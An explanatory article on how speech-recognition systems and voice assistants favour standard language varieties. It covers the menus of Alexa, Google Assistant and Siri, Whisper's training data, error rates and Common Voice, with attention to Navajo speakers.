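# Default languages in voice technology and the exclusion of Navajo and other minority-language speakers

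## Standard varieties and how a voice system turns speech into text

Voice technology is software that people operate by talking. It includes the assistants on phones and home speakers, dictation programs, automatic captions, and telephone lines that ask callers to say why they are calling. All of these depend on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text. Every ASR system covers only some languages, and within those it works better for some speakers than for others.

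A woman in Shiprock, New Mexico, who grew up speaking Navajo and learned English at school, might ask her phone's assistant in Navajo to call her sister. If the product has no Navajo setting, the software will process the sounds as English or another language on its list and return nonsense or an error message, however clearly she speaks. This is non-support, where the system does not handle the language at all. If she then switches to English, the assistant may get more of her words wrong than it would a newsreader's, because her English may have vowels, rhythms or turns of phrase that are common in her community but rare in the recordings the developers used. This is unequal performance, where the system handles the language but makes more errors for some of its speakers.

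These two exclusions are easily confused, but they need different remedies. A grandmother who speaks only Navajo needs a product that supports Navajo, while a cousin who speaks only English, in one of the varieties that linguists group as Native American English, needs better recognition of that English. Both exclusions involve a default, meaning the variety a system assumes unless the user or designer changes it.

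### What makes a variety standard

A variety is any form of a language, including what people call languages, dialects and accents. *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination* (Curzan, Queen and colleagues, 2023) uses the word because it does not imply that one form is better than another. The standard variety is the one that schools, government and dictionaries treat as correct.

Grammar has little to do with how a variety reaches that position. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, compares the process to standardizing electrical plugs. The aim is uniformity, so where speakers have two ways of saying something, only one becomes standard. English speakers use both *you were* and *you was*, and either could have been chosen. If *I seen it* had become standard, *I saw it* would be the mistake. People supply the schoolroom explanation about participles afterwards.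 Spelling shows most plainly that the choice is arbitrary, since Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both *soap* and *sope*.

The choice of a standard form depends on who uses it. The sociolinguist Einar Haugen described four stages of standardization, which Curzan and colleagues summarize. In selection, one variety, usually that of people with some social standing, becomes the shared one. Elaboration extends it to new uses such as law and science, codification fixes it in dictionaries and grammars, and acceptance makes it a qualification for education and many careers. James Milroy and Lesley Milroy later added diffusion, maintenance and prescription, and described standardization as an ideology as well as a process. These stages happen without a formal decision. In the United States, for example, broadcasters in the early and middle twentieth century settled on a roughly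 Midwestern pronunciation because it was neither Southern nor Northeastern.

Standard language ideology is the belief that one uniform variety is the correct one and that others depart from it. The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green called it "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language", and counted schools, the media and the courts among the institutions that promote it. In her 1997 chapter *The standard language myth*, she argues that nobody can point to spoken Standard American English, although most people feel able to describe it. Merriam-Webster's pronunciation editor, for instance, judged what was acceptable by listening to talk shows, news and weather reports, which feature only the few people who get on the air. Lippi-Green also describes a study by Dennis Preston in which 76 young white people from southern Indiana ranked the states for correct English, putting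 Mississippi last and their own part of the country among the best.

Linguists hold that no variety of a language is inherently more correct than another. The textbook chapter *Things linguists know about language* bases this claim mainly on how children learn. Children everywhere pass through the same stages at about the same ages, whatever they are learning to speak, and they know the rules of their own variety before they start school. If a language lacks a word, its speakers borrow or build one, as the K'iche' Maya Language Academy in Guatemala did when it coined "metal bird" for a helicopter. The claim does not mean that every variety is equally useful for every purpose. Milroy grants that a standard is understood over a much wider area than a local dialect, and compares its usefulness to that of common weights and measures. Accepting this does not require believing that people who speak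 otherwise speak badly. Milroy worries that in such judgments language stands in for class and ethnicity, so that people who would not openly discriminate on those grounds do so over grammar.

*Multilingualism and AI* (Schneider, 2022) argues that national standard languages would have been inconceivable without writing and print, and that the ideals of that period, such as a single normed pronunciation and spelling, still influence digital tools. But Schneider adds that companies build language technology for profit, from whatever machine-readable language the web and their customers supply, and that educational norms do not govern the result. A recognizer's default therefore need not exactly match the dictionary's standard, because it will lean towards whichever variety is most common in the data.

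### From sound to text

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the common designs for speech recognizers. One of its main examples is Whisper, which OpenAI released publicly.

A microphone first converts the sound wave into a stream of numbers, often 16,000 a second. The software then processes the speech as a particular language. On some products the user or the manufacturer has set this language; other systems identify it from the audio. Whisper puts a language tag at the start of its output, before an instruction to transcribe or translate, and the text that follows depends on that tag. The tags come from a fixed list, which includes one for the absence of speech but none for speech in an unlisted language. Speech in an unlisted language will therefore get the tag of whichever listed language the model gives the highest probability.

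Next, the software cuts the audio into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures each slice's energy in about 80 to 128 frequency bands. These measurements are called acoustic features. Thirty seconds of speech gives 3,000 slices, which Whisper condenses to 1,500. An English word in ordinary conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or about 25 of the original slices.

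A neural network in two parts turns the features into text. The encoder converts the slices into lists of numbers that describe each moment in the light of the whole clip. The decoder then produces the text one letter or word fragment at a time, and chooses each piece by its probability given the audio and the text so far. With X for the audio and y₁ to yₙ for the pieces of text:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

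The probabilities come from training, in which developers repeatedly run recordings with known transcripts through the network and adjust it so that the correct next piece becomes more probable. The second version of Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, most of it English. A network can favour Midwestern vowels without anyone writing a rule to that effect, because training fits it to the speakers in the recordings. Jurafsky and Martin write that speech is easier to recognize in the variety the system was trained on, and that regional or ethnic dialects can be quite difficult for a system trained only on standard speakers.

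Because the formula makes each piece depend on the text before it, the decoder also learns which strings of words are common. Developers often reinforce this with a separate language model, trained on text alone, that re-ranks the candidate sentences. If that text is mostly edited prose, and the audio leaves it unclear whether someone said *I seen it* or *I saw it*, the system will tend to choose the standard form.

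Other designs need fewer transcripts. HuBERT, for example, learns first from untranscribed recordings and then from a smaller transcribed set. This is important for low-resource languages, which have little recorded, transcribed or written material for training. But the output still has to be in some alphabet. In the English version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the last layer chooses among 29 symbols (the 26 English letters and a few extra characters), so it cannot produce the Navajo letter *ł*.

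A dictation program then puts the text on the page, a phone line uses it to route the call, and an assistant matches it to a command or passes it to a chatbot. Speech synthesis, software that turns text into spoken audio, lets the system answer aloud, so somebody must decide which variety it will speak. A chatbot adds a default of its own. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of ChatGPT on written prompts in ten varieties of English. In its replies, ChatGPT cut the features of Standard American English by 22 percent, those of British English by 28 percent, and those of each of the other eight varieties by more than 84 percent.

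When the text is wrong, the speaker usually has to repair it. In conversation, two people can share that work, which *Language subordination*, another chapter from the same textbook as *Things linguists know about language*, calls the communicative burden. The chapter describes an experiment by Lindemann (2003) that paired native English speakers with Korean students. Every exchange succeeded when the native speaker's attitude was neutral or positive, but a third failed when it was negative. A recognizer's failures come from its training rather than its attitude, though the speaker may not notice much difference. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) surveyed users of speech recognition at four sites. Of the participants in Tucson, Arizona, 88 percent said they spoke louder when it failed and 76 percent said they slowed down. Linguists call such changes, made in order to be understood, accommodation.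 Eighty percent reported giving up on it completely. These figures are self-reported, and because they are broken down only by site, they cannot isolate Navajo speakers.

### Counting the errors

Developers score a recognizer against a transcript that a person has made of the same recording. The usual measure is word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the two texts in the way that needs the fewest changes, counts the words the recognizer substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by N, the number of words the speaker actually said:

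WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the woman in Shiprock says *please call my sister in Shiprock tonight*, and the recognizer returns *call my sister in ship rock tonight*. It has deleted *please*, substituted *ship* for *Shiprock* and inserted *rock*. Three errors in the seven words she spoke give a word error rate (WER) of 43 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because insertions count as errors.

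Character error rate, or CER, is the same calculation on characters:

CER = (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of characters in the correct transcript

If someone says *sheep* and the recognizer writes *ship*, it has replaced one *e* with an *i* and dropped the other. Two errors in five characters give a CER of 40 percent, while the WER for the word is 100 percent. Researchers commonly report CER for Mandarin, which has no spaces between written words. CER is also useful for languages with very long words, because WER counts a whole word as wrong even if only one letter is.

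Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, so losing *please* counts as much as losing *sister*. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would like a better measure but have not agreed on one. WER also varies with the setting. The rates they list for American English, from around 2023 and 2024, are 1.4 percent for clearly recorded audiobooks, 11 percent for phone calls between family members and 25.5 percent for dinner parties. A gap between two groups of speakers therefore means little if one group was reading aloud and the other was chatting.

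A recognizer that gets the speaker's words exactly right can also be marked wrong if the person who made the transcript it is scored against changed *I seen it* to *I saw it*. Scorers remove some differences before counting errors. The typical rules that Jurafsky and Martin give for English include one that unifies American and British spelling, but none that deals with non-standard grammar.

### Navajo and its speakers

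Navajo speakers call themselves Diné and their language Diné Bizaad. It belongs to the Dene, or Athabaskan, family, whose other languages are spoken through western North America as far as Alaska. Its home is the Navajo Nation and the surrounding parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, though many Diné now live in cities elsewhere. The Navajo Nation made Diné Bizaad an official language in December 2024.

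Navajo has many speakers compared with other Indigenous languages in the United States. The U.S. Census Bureau's *In Some States, Native North American Languages Were Among the Most Spoken* (2025) reports that 161,174 people aged five and over spoke it at home, based on survey data for 2017 to 2021. That is about 47 percent of everyone who spoke a Native North American language. Nearly 81,000 of them lived in Arizona, where only English and Spanish have more speakers, according to Axios' *Navajo is Arizona's third most popular language* (2025), which used the same data. In the 2011 survey, 78.8 percent of those who spoke Navajo at home said they spoke English "very well". For the rest, about one in five, an English-language assistant is a poor option or not an option at all.

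The Census Bureau's 2013 figure was 166,826, so the number fell by a little over 3 percent, though the Bureau cautions that changes in how it coded languages may explain some of the differences between the years. The age of the speakers is more worrying. The University of New Mexico's *Navajo Sound Profile* cites 2017 fieldwork by the linguist Melvatha Chee, who found that most fluent speakers were over 40 and that few children were learning Navajo at home as a first language. Part of the reason is deliberate federal policy. From the late nineteenth century, the government set up boarding schools for Native children, often under missionary groups. The schools insisted on English and punished pupils for speaking their own languages, sometimes by washing out their mouths with lye soap. Many of those pupils later chose not to teach their children Navajo, to spare them the same treatment.

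The sounds of Navajo differ from those of English in ways that a recognizer has to learn. Navajo has 32 consonants and four basic vowels. Each vowel can be short or long, oral or nasal (with air passing through the nose, as in French *bon*), and high or low in tone, which makes 32 possible vowels. Pitch and length can distinguish one word from another. Tone alone doesn't prevent accurate recognition. Mandarin is also tonal, and by about 2024 recognizers had reduced the character error rate for Mandarin read aloud to 3.9 percent.

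Navajo is polysynthetic, meaning that a speaker builds a verb from a stem and a series of prefixes, and one long word can express what English says in a sentence. In *Navajo Speech Recognition Using Low-Resource Language Models*, Sutherland, Chee and Pattichis (2024) picked spoken commands for a small robot and wanted each to take less than a second. The expression for "on the right side", *nish'náájígo*, was too long, so they removed the prefix and suffix and kept *náájí*, while acknowledging that the result would sound odd in Navajo.

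The spelling marks all of these vowel contrasts. A hook under the letter shows a nasal vowel (*ą*), an acute accent a high tone (*á*), and a doubled letter a long vowel (*aa*). Low tone is unmarked. Robert Young and William Morgan published this system in 1937 while both worked for the Navajo Agency of the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs. From 1943 they also edited a newspaper in Navajo, which helped to standardize the spelling. Sutherland and colleagues write that the Diné did not create the system and had it forced on them as the only one available, but the history is more mixed, since Morgan was Navajo.

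Navajo also has varieties, which linguists have hardly documented. The usual word for "pants" is *tł'aajį' éé'*, but people in one part of the Navajo Nation say *jégi éé'*. Anyone who builds a Navajo speech recognizer will have to decide which varieties to record.

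## What the language menus of voice assistants show

Most voice assistants ask users to pick a language from a menu, and users whose language is missing have to pick another. In *Alexa, Google Assistant, and Siri’s language options*, Lau (2025), of York University in Canada, used an Echo speaker, a Pixel phone and an iPhone to record every option on the menus of Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri in February 2025. Lau also read 41 company and media texts from 2011 to 2024, including blog posts, press releases and research papers.

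| Assistant | Options | English options | English share | Languages after merging regional varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 18 | 6 | 33% | 10 |
| Google Assistant | 60 | 13 | 22% | 30 |
| Siri | 41 | 9 | 22% | 21 |

Lau counted each regional variety as a separate option, so Siri's 41 options include nine kinds of English. The last column merges regional varieties but keeps Mandarin and Cantonese separate, which reduces Alexa's 18 options to ten languages. Alexa also had bilingual settings that let a household speak either of two languages, and 17 of the 19 pairings included English.

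None of the three menus included Navajo or any other Indigenous language of North America. All three offered English and Spanish for the United States.

### Languages sorted by country

Nearly every option on the menus pairs a language with a place, as in "French (Canada)". Developers write this pair as a locale code, such as en-US, which joins two-letter codes for the language and the country. The Apple research papers that Lau read use es-MX for Mexican Spanish and de-DE for the German of Germany. Navajo also has a language code, *nv*, so developers could use nv-US if they had a Navajo product to label.

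Codes of this kind can distinguish Irish English from Indian English, but they group everyone in the United States under "English (US)". A newsreader in Chicago, a speaker of African American English in Atlanta and a Navajo teenager in Shiprock all choose the same option. Lau argues that this single American English is in practice the English of white Americans.

The label on a language option doesn't show whether developers trained its recognizer on a wide or narrow range of Americans. Mother Jones' *Hey Siri—Why Don't You Understand More People Like Me?*, from early 2021, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that Alexa's recognition models "work with many different dialects and variations in speech". Testing this claim requires error rates for different groups of speakers.

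Sorting by country is also a habit, not a technical necessity. Apple's *iOS and iPadOS 26 Feature Availability*, which lists what iPhones and iPads support in each language, includes "English (Scotland)" and Valencian among the languages for features that read text aloud.

The menus favour languages that a state has made official. Lau checked every country named in them that has an official language policy and found at least one official language on offer in each, except for New Zealand on Siri. Siri offered New Zealand English, which about 95 percent of New Zealanders speak but which had no official status. It did not offer Māori, which was official. For other countries, the menus often offered only English. All three assistants offered Irish English but not Irish, and Siri offered South Africans only one of their twelve official languages. Google also had versions of English for Belgium,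 Indonesia, Switzerland and Thailand, where English is not official.

Official status is therefore not enough to get a language onto a menu, particularly where English is also available. Lau counted only languages that are official across a whole country. This leaves out Inuktitut, which is official in the Canadian territory of Nunavut, and would also leave out Navajo, which is official in the Navajo Nation.

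All three menus list only English and French for Canada. The country's census agency has recorded 72 Indigenous languages and 400 other non-official languages spoken at home, and Lau argues that the menus marginalize all 472. Some of these speakers can still use an option meant for another country. A Tamil speaker in Toronto can choose Google's "Tamil (India)", and a Cantonese speaker in Vancouver can choose the option for Hong Kong. Alexa listed such options for Canadian users under a warning that they were "not fully supported in your country", so they were inconvenient but available. Cree speakers have no such option, and neither do Navajo speakers, who live almost entirely in one English-speaking country.

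### Google's standard accent for Bangla

The texts show more than the menus about how a company chooses one variety of a language. In 2015 Google researchers described building a synthetic voice for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. In a passage Lau quotes from their blog, they said they wanted "one unique speaker, with the standard accent". The team compiled a pronunciation dictionary, and the people who recorded speech followed it, speaking in a tone the team called friendly, knowledgeable and "Googly". Google's Bangladeshi community voted on whose voice came closest to the ideal. Google then released the dictionary under an open licence, so other developers could use the same pronunciations in their own products.

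Some of this is unavoidable, because a synthetic voice has to pronounce each word somehow, and Lau accepts that developers may need to reduce variation to get a system working. The choice still disadvantages speakers whose pronunciation the dictionary leaves out, and it is a clear case of standard language ideology, since the researchers took a standard accent for granted. However, the example concerns synthetic speech, so it is not evidence that Google's recognizer understood only that accent.

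Ten of the 41 texts used terms such as "native speaker" or "foreign accent". In one Apple project, translators had to be native speakers of the target language and live in the right region. Apple tested their English but took their command of the target language for granted.

### The assistants in late 2026

Siri's menu has barely changed since Lau's count. Apple lists 43 options for Siri's speech processing in iOS 26, the previous version of the iPhone software. They are the 41 that Lau found, plus European Portuguese and Vietnamese. Apple's *watchOS 27 Feature Availability*, for the current watch software, still lists English and Spanish as Siri's languages in the United States.

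Apple has rebuilt Siri as Siri AI, which it released first in English, on September 14, 2026, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. The five languages in that title followed in October. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's promise to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. Danish and Finnish, which the older Siri accepts, are on neither list. Their absence may have little to do with the languages themselves, because Apple does not yet offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union.

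Amazon has replaced Alexa with a more conversational version, Alexa+, in 13 countries. Amazon (2026) announces the release by country and plans to add more than ten countries in 2027. In Canada, Alexa+ works in English and French, and Amazon advertises it as "deeply attuned to both English and French Canadian culture". Amazon mentions no Indigenous language in either announcement.

The evidence is thinner for voice chatbots. In October 2024 Google said that Gemini Live, the spoken mode of its Gemini chatbot, would cover more than 40 languages. Neowin's *Google expands Gemini Live support to more than 40 languages* lists the nine options available that day: four kinds of English, German, French, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese and US Spanish. That list doesn't show what Gemini accepts in late 2026, and it is also unclear whether ChatGPT's voice mode can handle any Indigenous language of North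 America. Published lists are also a weaker guide to systems that identify the language from the audio.

Apple does provide keyboards for a dozen Indigenous languages of North America, including Navajo, Western Apache, Cherokee, Choctaw and Osage. iOS 27 adds Blackfoot, Comanche, Cree, Kiowa and Tsuut'ina, according to 9to5Mac (2026). A Navajo speaker can therefore text in Navajo with every hook and accent, though without autocorrection, which Apple offers for Cherokee but not for Navajo. The phone also has no Navajo setting for transcribing recorded messages.

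So Apple has not overlooked Navajo. A small team can design a basic keyboard with a few speakers, because it needs only the right characters in a sensible layout. Speech recognition needs many hours of recordings, and most of the companies' explanations concern whether that effort is worth the money.

### The companies' reasons

Amazon added Arabic to Alexa in 2021 as it was expanding in Saudi Arabia. In interviews that Lau cites, the Alexa manager Raf Fatani pointed to the country's good internet connections, high phone ownership and young population. Amazon promoted Khaleeji, the Arabic of the Gulf, alongside the formal standard. Google likewise presented an expansion of its speech products in Africa as part of the continent's "digital decade". Technology companies told Mother Jones that they offered so few accents partly because voice recognition was difficult to develop.

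If "market" means the number of speakers, the explanation fails for Siri. Siri supports Finnish, which has about 5 million native speakers. Mother Jones contrasted it with Swahili, Telugu and Marathi, which have nearly 100 million speakers each. Four years later, Lau's lists had Swahili on none of the three menus. Telugu and Marathi were options only on Google's, although Siri could recognize them when people mixed them with Indian English. The rollout of Siri AI is similarly out of line with speaker numbers. Norwegian, with about 5 million speakers, is due by the end of 2026. Arabic has hundreds of millions, but the technology site tbreak reported in September that Apple had announced no date for it, and Apple's October announcement did not include one either.

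The number of speakers explains Alexa's language menu better. All ten of its languages have more than 20 million speakers, and it offered neither Danish nor Finnish. Google Assistant offered Danish but not Finnish. The three companies evidently do not apply the same threshold.

Spending power explains the choice of languages better than the number of speakers does. Denmark, Finland and Norway are rich countries where many people can afford an iPhone. Safiya Umoja Noble, who studies racial bias in search engines, told Mother Jones that companies have long treated consumers of colour as "not a market that matters" in the way affluent customers do. But wealth does not explain why none of the three assistants in Lau's study had Catalan, which has more speakers than Danish or Finnish, many of them in one of Spain's richest regions. Apple offers Catalan as a language for the whole phone and has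 a Catalan voice for reading text aloud.

Apple gave Siri a Danish option even though most Danes can use English, so Catalan speakers' ability to use Spanish is not enough to explain why Siri lacks Catalan. The more obvious difference is that Danish is the main language of a sizeable state and Catalan is not. Support for such languages is only a tendency, since Siri lacks Polish, the language of a country of some 37 million people, while Google Assistant has it.

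For Navajo, these comparisons weaken the market argument but do not refute it. Finnish has about 30 times as many speakers as Navajo. Most Navajo speakers also report speaking English very well, so a Navajo option might sell few extra phones. The Danish case shows that a company will sometimes pay to support a language many of its customers could do without, but it does not show that a company would do so for 160,000 people.

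The shortage of data is a better explanation, but only a partial one. Danish and Finnish have national broadcasters, parliaments and a large written record, which help developers find speech and text. Navajo has much less. But companies can also create data when supporting a language matters enough to them. Google's researchers classed Bangla, which has more than 200 million speakers, as low-resource and collected recordings themselves.

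The ability to recognize a language also doesn't guarantee it a place on an assistant's menu. In 2024 Google announced support for 15 more African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, in three of its voice products, but Lau found none of them in Google Assistant in February 2025. Research models cover many more languages than any of these menus. An assistant also has to work out what the user wants, find an answer and usually speak it, and adding these abilities for each new language costs money. Amazon says that for Japan, its engineers, linguists and speech scientists worked with local teams on points such as levels of politeness.

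Demand for a language is hard to demonstrate when voice assistants do not yet support it. Amazon reports that Japanese customers interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years. It could not produce a comparable figure for Navajo, because a Navajo request would appear in its records, if at all, as English that the software had failed to recognize.

Lau concludes that the menus amount to a language policy that carries national standards into commercial products. The pattern supports this as a description of the menus' effect, but it does not establish the companies' motives, because a firm that cared only about revenue and had no view about correct speech might produce much the same list. Lau worked from public documents in English. Interviewing the developers, as Lau suggests, would be the way to find out how they chose.

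### Choosing an option and being understood

A voice assistant can also work poorly for people whose language is on its menu. The Mother Jones article describes a family in the United States who asked a Google speaker for a Bollywood song each evening and got the right one about half the time. The writer, who speaks English and four Indian languages, noticed that parent and daughter had begun to pronounce Hindi titles with an American accent.

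Switching to Google's Indian English did not improve recognition, although the child stopped changing the way she spoke. The Hindi setting recognized only a formal Hindi quite unlike the one the family used at home, and the writer had to look up the Hindi word for "movie". Their experience shows that users can learn little from an option's name about which variety of a language it recognizes. However, one household's experience in 2020 cannot establish an error rate, and Google has changed its software since.

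## How training data and design choices set the default

Before releasing a speech recognizer, developers choose whose speech to collect, how to transcribe it, and which test the system has to pass. How well the recognizer understands different speakers of a language depends on these choices. Markl and McNulty (2022) argue in *Language technology practitioners as language managers* that the people who make them set language policy, often without knowing it.

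### Policy without a policy document

Every language varies, so any collection of recordings includes some varieties and leaves out others. According to Markl and McNulty, developers tend to choose varieties that are widely spoken, prestigious and commercially promising. The system then works better for people who already speak that way, which adds to the prestige of their speech. Sociolinguists call attempts to influence how people use language "language management", whether or not a government makes them. Markl and McNulty argue that an engineer who chooses a training set is managing language, just as an education ministry is when it chooses the language of schools.

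The sociologist Ruha Benjamin reports that in 2015 an Apple researcher working on Siri asked a supervisor why African American English was not a priority when the company was developing Singaporean English. "Well, Apple products are for the premium market," the supervisor replied. Apple had published no policy on African American English, but an answer like that has the same effect as a policy. This account is based on a single remembered conversation, so it is weak evidence of what the rest of the company thought.

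Engineers who record whoever is nearby may not intend to set a language policy, but Markl and McNulty argue that ignoring variation is also a choice, because it leaves the prestigious variety in place. They concede that it is hard to tell how much beliefs about language shaped the older collections, and that business strategists may make the decisions in companies.

Following a system from plan to release can show plausible causes of unequal performance, but not how much each one contributes. If a recognizer makes more errors on a Navajo speaker's English, the developers may have recorded too few similar voices or trained the language model on edited prose, or the speaker may have a bad microphone. Separating these causes requires comparing two systems that differ in only one respect. Outsiders can rarely do this for a commercial product because the large companies do not document their training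 data in detail.

### Whisper and the transcribed web

OpenAI has said more about how it trained its speech recognizer, Whisper, than most companies have about theirs. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. About 117,000 hours pair speech in 96 languages other than English with transcripts in the same language, and 125,000 pair non-English speech with English translations. The remaining hours, roughly 438,000 or 64 percent of the total, are in English.

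*Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, a doctoral dissertation (Liang, 2026), lists the hours for 20 of the other languages. The table shows some of these figures beside the word error rates that Radford and colleagues measured on FLEURS, a test set of Wikipedia sentences read aloud in 102 languages.

| Language | Hours of transcribed speech | WER on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 438,000 | 4.2% |
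| German | 13,344 | 4.5% |
| Spanish | 11,100 | 3.0% |
| Catalan | 1,883 | 7.3% |
| Finnish | 1,066 | 9.7% |
| Norwegian | 266 | 9.5% |
| Welsh | 73 | 33.0% |
| Estonian | 41 | 21.9% |

Comparing languages, Radford and colleagues found that WER halves for every sixteenfold increase in training hours. Since 2 is the fourth root of 16, this means:

WER ∝ hours^(−1/4)

German has about 325 times as many hours of speech as Estonian, so the formula predicts an Estonian error rate about 4.2 times the German one. The actual ratio is 4.9. If the trend held for Estonian alone, halving its error rate would take about 656 hours instead of 41, and halving it again would take about 10,500.

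This is a correlation, and languages with little data may differ in other ways too. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean all did worse than their hours of training data predicted. Radford and colleagues suggest that these languages may be too distant from the European ones that dominate the data, or that Whisper's way of splitting text suits them badly. An experiment with smaller versions of the dataset gives firmer evidence that quantity matters. When the total rose from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, a medium-sized model's average WER across many languages fell from 92.4 to 36.4 percent. The full dataset, more than twelve times larger, reduced it only to 29.2 percent. But the experiment enlarged the data for all languages at once, so it cannot show what extra recordings of one language would do.

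Navajo is not among the 99 languages for which Whisper has a tag, and OpenAI's data filtering would have tended to keep it out anyway. An automatic detector guessed the language of each recording, and OpenAI discarded recordings whose transcripts were in a different language, unless the transcript was in English. A detector with no label for Navajo would have labeled a Navajo video as another language, so the video would probably have been discarded. If it had English subtitles, it might have entered the training data as a translation from the wrong language.

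Such mistakes happened on a large scale. Whisper's training data appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish. Radford and colleagues found that most of it was English audio with English captions, which the detector had labelled as Welsh. The figure for Māori may have a similar problem. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion that the user mmitchell opened on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a reply put Whisper's Māori data at about 1,400 hours. By that count, Whisper had more data for Māori than for Finnish, yet it got 38.5 percent of Māori words wrong on FLEURS, four times the Finnish rate.

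Newer models cover far more languages than Whisper, and one of them, Omnilingual ASR, supports more than 1,600.

### Common Voice and its volunteers

Mozilla's Common Voice leaves most of the choices to the public. Volunteers submit sentences, others read them aloud, and others check the recordings. According to *Pashto Common Voice* (2026), a recording counts as valid after two listeners approve it and is excluded after two reject it. Mozilla began with English in 2017 and opened the project to other languages the next year. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025) reports that the dataset grew from 1,368 hours in 19 languages to 33,815 hours in 137 languages by version 22.

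The amount of speech in each language depends heavily on whether somebody organizes the work. For Pashto, a team translated more than 1,200 pieces of text on the website and chose 1,053 sentences to start with. By version 24, in December 2025, 6,654 volunteers had recorded 2,769 hours, although listeners had validated only 976 of them, according to *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026). *Automatic Speech Recognition for the Basaà Language* (2026) reports that Basaà, a language of Cameroon, had 14 hours from 52 speakers in version 21.

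Even 14 hours may be an overstatement. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, a 2025 paper by Lau, Chen and colleagues at Google, found that less than half of the Basaà audio in version 17 was speech. (This is not the Lau who compared the assistants' menus.) Many prompts in such collections were single words or short phrases, so much of each recording was the silence before and after them.

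Version 17 of Mozilla's Common Voice dataset covered 124 languages and regional varieties, but not Navajo. Volunteers can ask Mozilla to add a language, so a later release may include it. A language can also be absent for reasons other than oversight. Markl and McNulty point out that speakers may disagree about whether they want their language in a voice system at all, and that crowdsourcing leaves the work to communities with little time or money.

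### Whose voices, and in what style

Companies can also collect speech from their customers. Google has trained recognizers on voice searches, and Facebook on public videos in 51 languages. Markl and McNulty object that a product's users are not a cross-section of the population, since poorer and older people are less likely to own the devices. The imbalance may grow over time, because people whose speech is recognized poorly have good reason to stop using the product, and so to stop supplying recordings.

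Even a representative sample would contain too little speech from small groups. If a developer recorded 1,000 hours of English from a representative sample of Americans, people who speak Navajo at home would contribute about half an hour. Markl and McNulty therefore want balanced data, in which small groups make up a larger share of the data than of the population.

The balance of speakers in Common Voice is hard to check. Markl and McNulty found that most contributors to its English collection had given no accent, and that only 15 percent had identified themselves as female. The accent labels included "Scottish English" and "England English", but the only one for the United States was "US English". There was no label for African American English, and the site did not ask about race or ethnicity. Under this scheme, which Mozilla was already replacing in 2022, a researcher could not have picked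 out Navajo speakers' English to measure its error rate. Lau and colleagues found that the Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole collections in version 17 each came from a single speaker.

Most Common Voice recordings are of people reading aloud, which favours careful speech and excludes fluent speakers who never learned to read their language. A Navajo grandmother who went to an English-only school might be the best speaker in her family and still be unable to contribute. Reading can also hide variation among those who do take part, because someone who says *jégi éé'* for "pants" at home will say *tł'aajį' éé'* if that is what the prompt has.

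A speech recognizer that learns mainly from recordings of people reading aloud may struggle with conversation. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had been trained to transcribe audiobooks. Both got 2.7 percent of the words wrong on clearly recorded audiobooks. On phone calls between friends and family, the error rate was 17.6 percent for Whisper and 34.8 percent for wav2vec 2.0. The two systems also differ in design and in the amount of transcribed speech they learned from, so training on read speech may explain only part of the gap.

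### Choosing a spelling and a label

Someone also has to decide how to transcribe the speech. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, which spell many common words differently (*jeg* and *eg* both mean "I"). Lau and colleagues tested a Bokmål recognizer on two collections and found a WER of 23.8 percent on the one labelled Bokmål and 49.1 percent on the one labelled Nynorsk. Substituted words accounted for nearly all the difference, but the team found that most of these were correct words in the other spelling, so the recognizer was much more accurate than its score suggested.

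Labels can also hide the use of a standard variety. FLEURS labels its Arabic as Egyptian, but Lau and colleagues found that 98.6 percent of the sentences were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabs learn at school. None of the 3,120 sentences labelled Cantonese was recognizably written in Cantonese, and nearly 90 percent were in Standard Written Chinese, which is based largely on Mandarin. A developer who trained and tested on such data could report a low error rate without learning how well the system transcribes everyday Cantonese.

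Lau and colleagues recommend that dataset builders agree on a script, spelling and variety with speakers and linguists before recording starts, and then give contributors detailed instructions. They call this language planning. It would make the data more consistent, but it would also create a new standard, with the same risk for speakers whose variety the planners leave out. Navajo already has an established spelling, so a Navajo project would face less of this problem than one for Taiwanese Southern Min, whose speakers have not agreed on an alphabet.

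### Splitting text into pieces

Whisper writes text using a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces. Developers build such a vocabulary by starting with single bytes, the basic units of stored text, and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text. Common strings in well-represented languages therefore become single pieces, while words in other languages tend to be split into several. Whisper can still write any character by combining pieces, including the Navajo *ł*, but it must have learned when to do so.

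Liang examined how Whisper chooses among these pieces in 20 languages that use the Latin alphabet, with about ten minutes of Common Voice speech for each. Liang set the correct language tag, had Whisper transcribe the audio, and then recorded the 50 most probable pieces at each step. In one Turkish recording, the speaker said *Silahlar*, "weapons", but Whisper returned *Selamun Aleykum*, "peace be upon you". The pieces of the correct word were among the candidates, ranked between first and seventh.

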